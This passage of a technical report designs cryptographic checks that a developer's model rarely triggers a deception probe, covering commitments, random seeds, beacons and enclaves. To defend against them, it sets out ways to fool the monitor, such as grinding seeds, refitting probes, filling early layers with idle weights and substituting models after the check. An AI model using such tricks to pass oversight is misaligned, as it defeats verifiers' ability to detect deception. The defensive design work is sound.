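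B also needs evidence of when A committed. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, describe a system that proves randomly chosen parts of a language model's computation. They point out that a timestamp on the random draw doesn't show when the prover's commitment became binding. A prover who registers many commitments can also wait for the draw and then pick the one that suits it, which committing should prevent. A service that both parties trust should therefore record exactly one commitment from A before the draw.

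### What the order guarantees

To state the guarantee, let $X = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the test inputs, and let $f(W, X) = 1$ if the model with weights $W$ passes on them and 0 if it fails. Let $F(W) = 1$ if the model has the property that the verifier wants on the distribution $D$. A finite test can't separate a model that only just has the property from one that only just lacks it. Luck and colleagues therefore add a relaxed property $\tilde F$, which is slightly easier to satisfy. A model that satisfies $F$ should pass, a model that doesn't satisfy even $\tilde F$ should fail, and a model in between may do either. Their theorem requires two bounds for every model $W$:

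$$\Pr_{X \sim D^n}[f(W,X) = 0] \le p_{\text{fn}} \ \text{ if } F(W) = 1, \qquad \Pr_{X \sim D^n}[f(W,X) = 1] \le p_{\text{fp}} \ \text{ if } \tilde F(W) = 0.$$

The false-negative rate $p_{\text{fn}}$ limits how often a good model fails, and the false-positive rate $p_{\text{fp}}$ limits how often a bad one passes. In an accuracy audit, $F$ could require an error rate of at most $t$ on the distribution. The test would pass models with an error rate of up to $t + \delta$ on the sample, and $\tilde F$ would allow up to $t + 2\delta$ on the distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, both rates are then at most $2e^{-2n\delta^2}$, which is below 0.1% for $n = 10{,}000$ inputs and $\delta = 0.02$.

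Given these bounds, a binding commitment and a sound proof system, an honest prover whose model satisfies $F$ passes except with probability $p_{\text{fn}}$. The guarantee against dishonest provers is called relaxed knowledge soundness. Suppose a prover gets the verifier to accept with probability $p_{\text{acc}}$. Then an efficient procedure can extract one of two things from that prover, with probability at least

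$$p_{\text{acc}} - \kappa - p_{\text{fp}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the small chance of fooling the proof system itself. It extracts either weights that fit the commitment and satisfy $\tilde F$, or two different models that fit the same commitment. Finding two such models would break the commitment, which should be infeasible. A prover who has no model that satisfies $\tilde F$ can therefore pass with a probability of at most about $\kappa + p_{\text{fp}}$.

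The prover should commit to a model before $X$ is drawn, because the bounds hold for each model separately. A random $X$ generally won't expose every bad model, since some bad model will have memorised the right behaviour on exactly those inputs. A prover who sees $X$ first can look for that model. If the prover commits first, the chance that a bad model passes the check on $X$ is at most $p_{\text{fp}}$.

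Many models may fit a practical commitment, so the proof has to rule out a prover who uses a different model for each $X$. If only one model fitted, the verifier would draw $X$ independently of it, and the false-positive bound would apply directly. The extraction procedure runs the prover on one set of inputs and recovers a model $W$ that passes. It then repeatedly rewinds the prover to just after the commitment and supplies fresh inputs until it recovers a passing model $W'$. If $W'$ differs from $W$, the procedure has found two models for one commitment. If they are the same, $W$ has passed on inputs independent of it, which a model that fails $\tilde F$ does with probability at most $p_{\text{fp}}$. The procedure needs at most two extractions on average.

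The theorem assumes that the verifier really does draw from $D$, which a rival like B might not do.

### Alarm rates in place of accuracy

Luck and colleagues don't discuss probes, so applying their theorem to readouts is an inference. It seems safe, because $f$ can be any condition on the model and the inputs that satisfies the two bounds and that the prover can prove. Their closest example is demographic parity, the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Like a readout, it can be computed without the correct answer for each input.

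For A and B, $f(W, X) = 1$ if none of the 3,000 readouts exceeds $\tau$. Let $F$ be an alarm rate of at most 1 in 30,000 and $\tilde F$ an alarm rate below 1 in 1,000. In the worst cases,

$$p_{\text{fp}} = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{3000} \approx 5\%, \qquad p_{\text{fn}} = 1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{30000}\right)^{3000} \approx 10\%.$$

The example's 95% confidence and nine-in-ten chance that an honest model passes come from these figures. The false-negative rate also affects secrecy, since the theorem guarantees full zero knowledge only if $p_{\text{fn}}$ is negligible. Here an honest A fails about one check in ten, and from each failure B learns that at least one reply raised an alarm.

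An accuracy test compares each answer with the correct one, so the prover can adjust only the model. A readout also depends on the probe and the threshold. If A can still choose these after the draw, it can fit the probe to the test prompts instead of the model. Suppose A tried 100 probes after the draw, roughly one for each direction that Boxo and colleagues found in their larger models, and each had a 5% chance of passing a bad model. If the probes' results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the model would be above 99%.

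The data for fitting the probe need similar protection. A can prove that it followed the agreed recipe, but as with a proof of training, following the recipe on the wrong data gives a bad result. If A knew the fitting prompts before it committed to the model, it might train the model to represent deception one way on those prompts and another way elsewhere. This attack is speculative, but a longer sequence of steps would prevent it with little extra work. A first commits to the model, and the parties then draw the prompts for fitting and calibration. A fits the probe, sets the threshold and commits to both. The parties draw the 3,000 test prompts only after that.

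Before committing to a model, A can still train it on practice prompts from the generator. The theorem still holds, because a model that has learned to avoid alarms across $D$ does have a low alarm rate on $D$. But if the generator could produce only 5,000 different prompts, A could train on every one, and the low alarm rate would be true but nearly worthless. The generator needs far more possible prompts than A could train on, and they should differ in substance as well as wording.

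### What the commitment has to cover

Replies and readouts depend on settings as well as weights. If A can still change any one of the settings below after seeing the test prompts, it can use that setting to pass.

| Setting | What A could do after seeing the prompts |
|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tune the model on the prompts that raise alarms |
| Tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) | Split certain words differently, so that the network receives different input |
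| Numerical precision and rounding rules | Choose a format in which a readout just above the threshold falls below it |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) | Add an instruction to report failures plainly, for the test only |
| Probe, with its layer, token positions and coefficients | Choose a probe that misses the lies in these replies |
| Threshold | Raise it above the highest readout |
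| Decoding rule and random seed | Try different seeds until no reply raises an alarm |

A can publish the threshold and the decoding rule, and keep the system prompt secret by publishing only a commitment to it. Song's design commits to nearly all the settings that affect a reply, including the templates that turn a conversation into model input and the rules for when a reply stops. The design has no probe, so A would have to add the probe and threshold.

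Lim and Yong's software computes hashes of the model's main weight matrices and of the scaling factors for its activations. But they note that a proper registry would also have to cover the normalisation parameters (which rescale activations inside each layer), the tokenizer version, the decoding rule and the software version. If B relied on the hashes alone, A could alter the normalisation parameters, which would change the readouts but not the hashes.

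Precision is a particular problem because most full proofs cover a whole-number copy of the model. Lim and Yong compared such a copy of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, with a floating-point version at 334,705 positions in a standard test text. The two produced the same next token only about 85% of the time. An earlier copy produced nonsense because it used too few bits for the vector that passes from layer to layer, yet proofs about it could have been just as valid. In A's 200-token replies, one different token can change everything after it, though the two versions may agree more often on text the model writes itself. If A proves readouts for a copy, the alarm rate applies to the copy. A should then either serve that copy to its users or commit to the formats its servers use. Song's design commits to the servers' formats, but it tolerates too many errors for a readout.

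A needs no random seed if it always chooses the most likely token. If the parties sample replies instead, A must not be able to influence the randomness once it knows the prompts. In Song's design, the provider commits to a secret key for sampling but also contributes a fresh number to each response, and the design doesn't try to stop it from redrawing that number. For the check, the randomness should depend only on the committed seed and the prompt, or include a contribution from B.

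### Linking the deployed model to the checked one

From the check, B learns about the weights inside the commitment $C$, but A's customers need to know that the same weights produced the replies they receive. For a query $x$ and a reply $y$, A can prove that it knows weights that match $C$ and that the model with these weights and the committed settings returns $y$ for $x$. This proof doesn't involve the probe and is connected to the check only through $C$, which the verifier can sign after the check to mark it as approved. The per-query proofs from South and colleagues are of this kind and reuse the cryptographic keys from the evaluation. In Song's design, the client adds a fresh number to each request, which stops the provider from returning an old reply with its old proof.

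Proving every reply would take a lot of computation. The most efficient full proof that Song knows of takes about 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as a production server takes to process the prompt. A could instead reply at once and produce a proof only when a customer challenges the reply. If A used another model for 1% of its replies and customers challenged 300 replies at random, they would have a 95% chance of challenging at least one reply from that model. A couldn't prove that reply unless the checked model would have given the same one. But random challenges work only if A can't predict them, and they would rarely expose a substitute that A used for a single customer.

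If A changes the weights or the system prompt, it needs a new commitment, and the old check doesn't cover the new version.

However many of these proofs A produces, they cannot show that A has no second model, because each proof covers only weights that fit $C$. A could run another model for its own staff, for one government customer or for replies that nobody challenges. To rule this out, B would need to know what runs on every computer that A controls, which would require evidence from outside the proofs, such as inspections of A's data centres.

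The commitment also does not show that the committed model is the product A advertises. Lim and Yong write that a commitment "binds particular weights, not a marketing name". B can test whether the two match by using the product as an ordinary customer and demanding proofs that its replies came from the model committed to in $C$.

Even then, the model may differ from its description. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, filled a large declared architecture with weights that compute only what a much smaller model would, and the proofs for the large model remained valid. The paper's peer reviewers doubted that providers would gain much from this, since customers often judge a model by its answers rather than its size. The idle layers could matter more for a probe check. Gong and colleagues put them after the working layers, but A could presumably put them first. Layer 40 of 60 might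 then contain little more than the encoded input, leaving the probe almost nothing to read. B's positive controls should reveal this, because a probe at that layer could not tell the deceptive replies from their honest counterparts.

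## Drawing inputs with randomness neither side controls

The commit-sample-prove guarantee assumes that someone draws the test inputs honestly after the prover has committed to its model. A and B have agreed on a generator $G$, so they need to draw only one random number, the seed. $G$ computes all 3,000 prompts from the seed, with $x_i = G(\text{seed}, i)$ for $i = 1, \dots, 3000$, so whoever controls the seed controls which prompts are tested.

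Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019), in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, describe the same problem in factory inspections. If a producer can predict which items the auditor will sample, it can make those items properly and falsify all the others. If the auditor can secretly control the sample, it can claim to have drawn at random while steering the result. The seed therefore has to be unpredictable to A when A commits, and B must not be able to choose it. Customers and regulators may also want to check afterwards that both conditions held. The main ways of producing a seed differ on all these points:

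| Source of the seed | What A could do | What B could do | What outsiders can check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| B picks it | Nothing, unless B colludes | Try many seeds and keep the one with the most awkward prompts | Only that the prompts follow from the seed |
| Both commit to numbers, then reveal them | Refuse to reveal when its model would fail | Refuse to reveal when it dislikes the prompts | That the numbers match, but not that A and B chose them independently |
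| Hash of A's commitment | Try many commitments in private | Nothing | The seed, but not how many commitments A tried |
| Public randomness beacon | Register many commitments, or collude with the operator | Collude with the operator | The seed and its date |

### A seed from the verifier

In the simplest method, A registers its commitment, B generates a random seed and sends it to A, and both run the generator. This is safe for B but less so for A. B can't compute readouts without the weights, but it can see which prompts a seed produces and guess which of them might cause false alarms. Suppose 1% of the generator's prompts are contentious, for example because the user asks for a cover story. A seed chosen at random would give about 30 of these in 3,000 prompts. By trying a million seeds on its own computer, B could probably find one that gives nearly 60.

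*PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) also lets the verifier pick. Its protocol is for data markets, where a model owner wants to know how useful a dataset would be before buying it. To save computation, the model owner and data owner score only a small subset of the data. The data owner claims that the subset is representative, meaning that all but a share $\delta$ of the data points lie within an agreed distance of some member of it. The data owner commits to every point, the model owner, as verifier, picks some at random, and the data owner proves in zero knowledge that each of these is close enough to the subset. The commitments hide the points, so the model owner can't deliberately choose ones that are far from the subset. B can read the prompts, so it has more room than the model owner to bias its choice.

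According to their theorem, if $\lceil c \ln n / \delta \rceil$ challenges on a dataset of $n$ points all succeed, the subset is representative with probability at least $1 - n^{-c}$. But the protocol also accepts when up to a fraction $\delta$ of the challenges fail. Under that looser rule, a subset that barely violates the condition would pass about half the time, no matter how fairly the model owner picked it.

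Wong and colleagues also use random picks to reduce the work of proving. The prover commits to the weights, the inputs and every activation, but proves only the layers and inputs that the verifier picks. If the prover falsifies 10 of 100 results and the verifier picks 25 inputs and 6 of 10 layers for each, the verifier catches the cheating more than 80% of the time while checking only 15% of the computation. Like Song's sampled proofs, this method is too loose for A's check. A model with an alarm rate of 0.1% raises about 3 alarms on 3,000 prompts. If A falsified only those 3 results, at one layer each, and B sampled the same shares of prompts and layers, B would catch the cheating only about 39% of the time.

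### Committing to random numbers and revealing them

If neither party trusts the other to pick, they can use a method that goes back to Manuel Blum's *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1983):

1. A, which has already committed to its model, picks a random number $r_A$, and B picks $r_B$. Each publishes a commitment to its number.
2. Once both commitments are public, each party reveals its number and the other checks it against the commitment.
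3. The parties combine the numbers bit by bit into the seed, $r_A \oplus r_B$, where each bit of the seed is 1 if the corresponding bits differ and 0 if they match.

If at least one number is random and independent of the other, the seed is random too. Without the commitments, the side that sent its number second could choose it to produce any seed it wanted.

However, one party has to reveal last. If B reveals first, A can compute the seed, generate the prompts and measure the readouts before it reveals $r_A$. If A finds an alarm, it can claim that its server crashed and ask to start again. If B allows ten restarts, the chance that a model with an alarm rate of 0.1% passes rises from 5% to 43%. Cryptographers call this the last-revealer problem.

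Making A reveal first is an easy improvement. B can then see the prompts before deciding whether to reveal, but still can't see the readouts, so it has less to gain from refusing.

Penalties also help. A gains nothing by refusing, because B counts a refusal as a failed check. B can't fail the check, so its penalty has to be financial. Wong and colleagues faced a similar problem at the end of their protocol, where the party due to send the last message could learn the score and leave without sending it. They propose that both parties pay a deposit and that the last sender submit its message in encrypted or hashed form by a deadline. If it doesn't, it loses its deposit and the other party gets compensation. However, the deposit has to exceed what B would gain by refusing, and a rival might accept losing some money to delay A's product.

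Another remedy is a delay function, a computation whose steps must run one after another, so that extra computers don't speed it up. Some delay functions produce a short proof that lets others check the result quickly. Suppose the seed is the output of a one-hour delay function on $r_A$ and $r_B$, and both parties must reveal their values within ten minutes. A then can't learn the seed before deciding whether to reveal $r_A$, unless its hardware is more than six times as fast as the parties assumed.

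*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant in which the prover never reveals its number. A bank explains a loan decision by fitting a simple linear model to its network's predictions at random points around the applicant's data. Because the bank could make a biased decision look innocent by choosing the points itself, it commits to a secret number $r_p$ during setup, and each customer sends a number $r_v$ with the application. A hash function with the key $r_p + r_v$ generates the points, and the bank proves in zero knowledge that it used the committed number and computed the points correctly. With 300 points and networks of two 16-neuron layers, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes.

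The bank can still refuse to send the proof. The method also depends on customers choosing $r_v$ at random. If the bank's own app sent the same $r_v$ for everyone, the bank would know it in advance and could try values of $r_p$ until it got points that suited it. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that ExpProof can't stop a bank from training its model to give innocuous explanations for biased predictions.

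### Grinding when the seed is a hash

A and B could avoid exchanging numbers by making the seed a hash of A's commitment, $\text{seed} = H(C)$. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length number that looks random, and any change to the input gives an unrelated number. Once A publishes $C$, anyone can compute the seed, and B cannot influence it.

But A can try again as often as it likes. Since $C = \mathrm{Commit}(W; r)$ depends on the secret random number $r$, a new $r$ gives a new commitment, a new seed and 3,000 new prompts for the same weights. A can run each set of prompts in private and publish only a commitment whose prompts raise no alarms, which is called grinding. Removing $r$ wouldn't prevent it, because A could change one weight by a negligible amount to get a new hash.

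A model with a true alarm rate of 0.1%, just too high for the claim, passes one draw with probability $p \approx 0.0497$. For a 95% chance of at least one pass, the number of commitments $k$ that A needs is given by

$$1 - (1-p)^k \ge 0.95 \iff k \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx 58.7.$$

About 60 fresh commitments are therefore enough. A can abandon each attempt at the first alarm, and it needs no proofs until it finds a commitment that passes. On average, it would find one after 20 attempts and about 19,000 prompts, which is a trivial amount of computation. Grinding becomes harder quickly as the alarm rate rises:

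| True alarm rate | Chance of passing one draw | Average commitments tried | Average prompts run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 20 | 19,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.25% | 400 | 200,000 |
| 0.5% | 1 in 3.4 million | 3.4 million | 680 million |
| 1% | 1 in 12 trillion | 12 trillion | 1.2 quadrillion |

At an alarm rate of 0.5%, A would have to generate up to about 136 billion tokens, which a large developer could probably afford. At 1%, grinding is infeasible. With a hashed seed, a model might therefore pass on 3,000 prompts even if its alarm rate is about five times the limit in the claim.

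Other checks on generated inputs can have the same weakness. Han (2025), in *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness*, avoids the heavy computation needed to verify a network's robustness exactly. The method uses verifiable randomness and proves the network's forward pass in zero knowledge. In experiments on small synthetic networks, it could distinguish fair models from unfair ones. If verifiable randomness means only that anyone can confirm the inputs follow from a seed, a prover could still have tried many seeds before choosing one.

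### The Fiat-Shamir transform

Grinding is a familiar problem in cryptography because many zero-knowledge proofs also get their random numbers from a hash. In an interactive proof such as sumcheck, the verifier sends random numbers as challenges. The Fiat-Shamir transform replaces each challenge with a hash of the statement and all the messages so far. The prover can then produce the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it later.

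The Fiat-Shamir transform is secure if the hash function behaves like a random function. A cheating prover can still grind, but for standard protocols, computing $Q$ hashes raises its chance of success by a factor of about $Q$ at most. If a cheating prover can fool a protocol with a probability of one in $2^{127}$, the figure Liang and colleagues calculated for theirs, then even $2^{80}$ hashes would raise its chance to only about one in $2^{47}$, or one in 140 trillion. But a bad model has a one in 20 chance of passing a single draw of 3,000 prompts, so a few dozen hashes are enough to find a draw it passes. A and B can therefore use Fiat-Shamir inside the proof, but they shouldn't use it to draw the prompts.

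The hash also has to cover the complete statement, which here includes the commitment, the probe, the threshold and the prompts. If it leaves out any part, a prover may be able to compute the challenges first and then choose that part to fit them. Developers of real proof systems have made this mistake.

Real hash functions aren't truly random, and cryptographers have long known of protocols, contrived to fail, that become insecure when a real hash replaces the random challenges. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, attacked a standard type of proof based on sumcheck. For any hash function, they could construct a program and an accepted proof of an output the program doesn't give. They also showed how to rewrite any program so that it computes the same results but allows a false proof. The security of such a proof can therefore depend on how the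 program is written, as well as on what it computes.

In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security expert Schneier finds the result exciting in theory but doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks, because it still works only in highly contrived situations. A and B can take a simple precaution anyway. The attack needs a specially written program, so A shouldn't write the program that the proof covers. The parties could generate it from the public architecture and probe with a standard tool. B could also send live challenges instead of relying on a hash, but then the proof would convince only B.

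### Seeds from a public beacon

A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes fresh random values at set times. NIST, the US standards agency, runs a prototype that posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each output, called a pulse, has a number, a time stamp, a signature and a hash of the previous pulse, so even the operator can't change an old pulse without detection. Kelsey and colleagues credit the cryptographer Ron Rivest with motivating the project by pointing out that public randomness could help audit voting machines.

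To use the beacon, A registers $C$, and both parties wait for a pulse they specified in advance, such as the first one at least ten minutes after registration. The seed is the hash of $C$ and that pulse. Since A can't know the pulse when it commits, it can't test commitments in private. The rule has to identify a single pulse. If A could choose any pulse from the following hour, it would have 60 draws, enough for a 95% chance of passing with an alarm rate of 0.1%.

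Outsiders can look up the pulse by its time, check its signature and recompute the prompts. They also need a reliable record of when A registered $C$. In the first NIST format, checking that two distant pulses belonged to the same chain required processing every pulse between them, more than two million for 2013 to 2018. Kelsey and colleagues designed the second version to require fewer than 200, even for pulses 50 years apart.

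The remaining risk is a dishonest operator, who could compute pulses far in advance and give them to A, which could then grind as before. To limit this, the second version lets operators insert unpredictable values from outside sources into the chain. Nobody can compute the pulses after an outside value until that value is known.

Rival states might not trust each other's beacons, but they can combine them. In Kelsey and colleagues' format, each pulse contains a commitment to a random number that the next pulse reveals. If all the beacons publish at the same moment, each operator must choose its number before it sees the others. The combined seed is then random if at least one operator is honest.

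The last-revealer problem can return, because an operator that sees the other pulses first could claim an outage and withhold its own. If the parties have agreed to leave out a missing beacon, a single operator can choose between two seeds this way. If it colludes with A, it could raise a bad model's chance of passing from 5% to nearly 10%.

drand, a system in which a network of servers produces random values together, avoids this by sharing the work. Its specification lists schemes based on BLS signatures, a kind of digital signature with exactly one valid signature for each message and key. The servers hold shares of a secret key, and any large enough group of them can sign. In a network where 10 of 15 servers have to sign, up to 5 can go silent without changing or blocking the value. But 10 dishonest servers could compute future values and pass them to A. Under the chained scheme, the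 message that the servers sign includes the previous signature. Under the unchained scheme, it is only the number of the round, so an outsider can check a value without looking at earlier ones.

### Counting attempts

Even with a beacon, A could register 60 commitments for the same model and show B only the one that passed. The parties should allow only one registered commitment per model version and count every attempt, including failures and checks that A abandoned. They should also count attempts by A's subsidiaries, because A could otherwise spread its commitments among them.

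A ban on second attempts would be too harsh, because an honest model fails about one check in ten, and a developer that finds a real fault should be able to fix it. But B can't tell a repaired model from the same model with a new $r$. A fair solution is to make each attempt harder than the last. If a bad model has at most a $0.05/2^j$ chance of passing attempt $j$, its total chance over any number of attempts stays below 5%. For an alarm rate of 0.1% and a pass rule of no alarms, attempt $j$ needs

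$$n_j = \frac{\ln(20 \cdot 2^j)}{-\ln(1 - 0.001)}$$

prompts, rounded up. This is about 3,690 for the first attempt and 4,380 for the second, with roughly 690 more for each further attempt.

If B can't count A's attempts, it can allow for grinding by using a larger sample. To keep the chance of a pass below 5% over $K$ attempts, the test needs about $\ln(20K)/0.001$ prompts. That is about 7,100 for 60 attempts and 16,800 for a million. Making a million attempts would require A to run about a billion prompts. But an honest model with a false alarm on 1 in 30,000 prompts would pass the larger test only 57% of the time. The parties would have to raise the threshold, or allow a few alarms and increase the sample further.

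For the office assistant, A and B could combine these measures as follows:

1. A registers $C$ with a service that both parties trust and that keeps a public list of A's earlier attempts.
2. Within five minutes, B publishes a random number $r_B$. If B misses the deadline, $r_B$ is zero.
3. The seed is the hash of $C$, $r_B$ and the first values that the NIST beacon and drand publish at least ten minutes after registration.
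4. A proves the readouts by an agreed date. If it doesn't, the attempt counts as a failure.

B's number, $r_B$, protects B if A colludes with both beacons, because A must commit before seeing it. The beacon values protect A, because B must publish $r_B$ before seeing them. The earlier draw of prompts for fitting and calibrating the probe needs its own beacon values.

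## Keeping test inputs secret and limiting what results reveal

To prove the readouts, A has to run its model on the 3,000 prompts, so it sees all of them. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the prompts from outsiders but not from A. This doesn't invalidate the current check, because A registered its model before the prompts existed, but it weakens later ones, because A can train its next model on the prompts. A can also practise on unlimited prompts of the same kind, because it knows the generator.

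B can avoid the second problem by keeping its generator secret until A has committed. To hide the prompts for longer, the parties need to run the model where A can't watch, either in sealed hardware or on encrypted data.

### A commitment from the verifier

A secret generator gives B a new opportunity to cheat. B could use A's product as an ordinary customer, look for requests that the model answers in character, and fill the generator with them to cause false alarms. B should therefore commit to the generator before it can study the model:

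1. B publishes a commitment to the generator's code.
2. A registers its commitment $C$.
3. The beacons publish the seed.
4. B opens its commitment, and both parties run the generator on the seed.

The commit-sample-prove guarantee still holds, because A fixed its model without knowing the prompts and neither side chose the seed. But if A has already released the model by step 1, B's commitment only prevents later changes to the generator. B's commitment also needs a secret random number, as A's does. If B published a plain hash, A could hash a public benchmark and check whether the two match.

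A loses its say over a generator it can't see. The parties could agree on a description in words, such as "reports on office tasks, half of them with bad news", and ask a neutral expert to compare the code with it. Another safeguard comes from the accuracy protocol in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. It is for a customer who wants to check a provider's model before buying, and it assumes that obtaining a labelled test example (cost $E$) is more expensive than proving the model's output on it ($Z$), which in turn is more expensive than just running the model ($P$). For a test set of $N$ examples, the simpler version has five steps:

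1. The provider publishes a hash of its weights, and the customer publishes a hash of the test set.
2. Each puts $2NE$ plus a small fee into escrow.
3. The customer reveals the test set. The provider can run its model and leave at this point, in which case the customer pays it $NP$ for the computation.
4. If the provider stays, it sends the model's outputs with proofs.
5. If the model reaches the agreed accuracy, the customer pays $2NZ$. If not, the provider loses its $2NE$ to the customer.

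The exit in step 3 protects an honest provider from a customer who submits impossible examples to win the deposit. But it also lets a provider with a bad model see the whole test set and leave without losing its deposit. The protocol discourages this by requiring another large stake for each model, and customers should deal only with providers that fail at most 1% of their checks. A dishonest provider would then have to pay the fees for 99 sham checks to offset each exit.

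A second version limits how much the provider sees before deciding whether to continue. The provider picks a random subset of the examples, inspects only those, and then leaves or continues. If it continues, it receives the rest, and it loses its whole deposit if it stops later. Only the rest count towards the result. B could commit to 3,500 prompts and let A inspect 500 of them. If B had made 1% of the prompts contrived, A would have a 99.6% chance of finding at least one. The inspection wouldn't help a bad model pass on the other 3,000 prompts, because A would already have committed to the model.

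These proofs were for a small image classifier. The 2022 version of the paper puts the cost for 600 examples at about $100, and a later version puts it at about $64.

### Secure enclaves

*TRUCE* (2024) sorted the ways of testing a model on a private benchmark by whom the parties trust: the model's owner, the benchmark's owner or a third party. A secure enclave, which is a sealed area of a chip, moves much of this trust to the chip's manufacturer. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It also produces an attestation, which is a hash of the enclave's running software signed with a secret key from the factory. A and B each check that the hash matches a program they have both approved. A then sends its encrypted weights, and B sends its encrypted prompts. The program runs the model and releases only the result they agreed on.

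Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype in which the enclave releases one aggregated result. An attestation ties this result to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and goes into a public log. Running a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in enclaves on ordinary processors cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the rest of the gap came from not using a GPU. They expected GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

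In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used a GPU enclave to test a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and covered subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit evaluation institute, encrypted the prompts and judged the model's outputs. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, a figure they took from a 2023 post by NVIDIA, the GPU's maker, rather than from their own measurements. They regard legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

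The pilot's security is less encouraging for A and B than its cost. An enclave protects prompts only if the approved program doesn't copy them elsewhere, so both sides must be able to inspect the program. Google couldn't remove all of its proprietary code in time, and AVERI agreed to go ahead with parts nobody had fully checked. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation. The pilot shows that two organisations were willing to work this way, but it gives little evidence that the setup would stop a developer determined to read the prompts.

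A developer could also attack the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one manufacturer's enclaves, says the design does not protect against attacks by someone with physical possession of the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two such attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker inserts a device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. Both work because current enclaves encrypt the same data at the same address identically until the key changes. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack, but this doesn't help B if A owns the data centre. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand attack by a state, and suggest, as an alternative, using a data centre that both sides trust.

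If A extracted the chip's signing key, it could forge a result as well as read the prompts. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that each party can decide which attestation to believe. But breaking any one of the enclaves would then leak the secrets. A and B could instead run the zero-knowledge prover inside a single enclave. B would check the proof, so breaking the enclave would reveal the prompts to A but wouldn't let A fake the readouts. This combination is untested, and it would lose the enclave's main advantage, its low computing overhead.

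Model size is another limit. The Gemini pilot ran on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, which can hold fewer than 80 billion 8-bit weights. Trask and colleagues describe clusters of many GPUs as the next step.

### Computing on encrypted data

Cryptography can hide the prompts without special hardware. In secure multi-party computation, the parties split the weights and prompts into random-looking shares and compute on the shares together, so neither sees the other's data. With homomorphic encryption, B encrypts the prompts, A runs its model on the encrypted data, and only B can decrypt the result.

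Both methods are still very slow for language models. Das, Azad and Saxena reviewed 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) and found that the largest model run under conventional protection had 13 billion parameters, a size not exceeded since 2024. For a model with 70 billion parameters, they project that generating one token would take from about two minutes to several hours. Replies of 200 tokens to 3,000 prompts require up to 600,000 tokens. Generating them one after another at 115 seconds each, the fastest projection, would take more than two years. That excludes the time a trusted helper would need to prepare roughly 1.4 terabytes of keys in advance for every token.

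By comparison, *Sable* reports a proof for a 32-billion-parameter model and a 4,096-token sequence that took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. At that rate, 3,000 proofs would take about 77 hours and cost $192, but they wouldn't hide the weights. *Sable* also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide them. For a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion per token, FlashProve proves 1,024-token sequences at about 111 tokens per second on one GPU. At that speed, 3,000 sequences would take about eight hours. Neither estimate includes the probe.

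Most of the encrypted methods also assume more honesty than B can expect from a suspected cheater. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn secrets, and only four protect against parties who break the protocol. With a semi-honest system, A could enter the weights of a harmless model instead of the ones in $C$, and B would need an additional proof to rule this out.

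| Method | Who sees the prompts | What the parties rely on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A runs the prover openly | A and B | Cryptography | About 41 to 50 times the computing time of the model itself, for a recent proof that doesn't hide the weights |
| Enclave | B only | The chip's manufacturer, the host and the approved program | Under 5% extra on a GPU, by the manufacturer's figure |
| Prover inside an enclave | B only | The enclave for secrecy, cryptography for the result | At least as much as an open proof |
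| Computing on encrypted data | B only | Cryptography and, in most systems, parties who follow the protocol | Minutes to hours per token for a large model |

The first method is enough for the office assistant as long as new prompts are easy to produce. Enclaves make more sense for prompts that experts have to write by hand.

### Using the same prompts again

Once A has seen a prompt, B can't use it as a fair test of A's next model, since A may have trained on it. The simplest solution is to retire all 3,000 prompts after each check and draw new ones. This takes almost no work if the generator is one that A and B agreed on. If the generator is secret, B reveals its code when it opens the commitment, so B would have to write a new generator for the next check. B could keep the code secret by sending A only the prompts and a zero-knowledge proof that the committed generator produced them from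 the seed. But A would still see 3,000 examples of the generator's output in each check, and could imitate them.

The other solution is to keep the prompts in an enclave and tell A only whether its model passed. (In an ordinary proof, a single pass bit hides nothing from A, because A computes the readouts itself.) A still learns a little from each result. Suppose it submits $K$ versions of its model and adapts each one to the earlier results. Before version $j$, there are $2^{j-1}$ possible sequences of passes and failures, so any fixed strategy could lead to at most $2^{j-1}$ different models at that point, and to fewer than $2^K$ overall. On $n$ hidden prompts, each model with an alarm rate of at least $r$ passes with a probability of at most $(1-r)^n$. The chance that a bad model ever passes is therefore below 5% if

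$$2^K (1-r)^n \le 0.05 \iff n \ge \frac{\ln 20 + K \ln 2}{-\ln(1-r)}.$$

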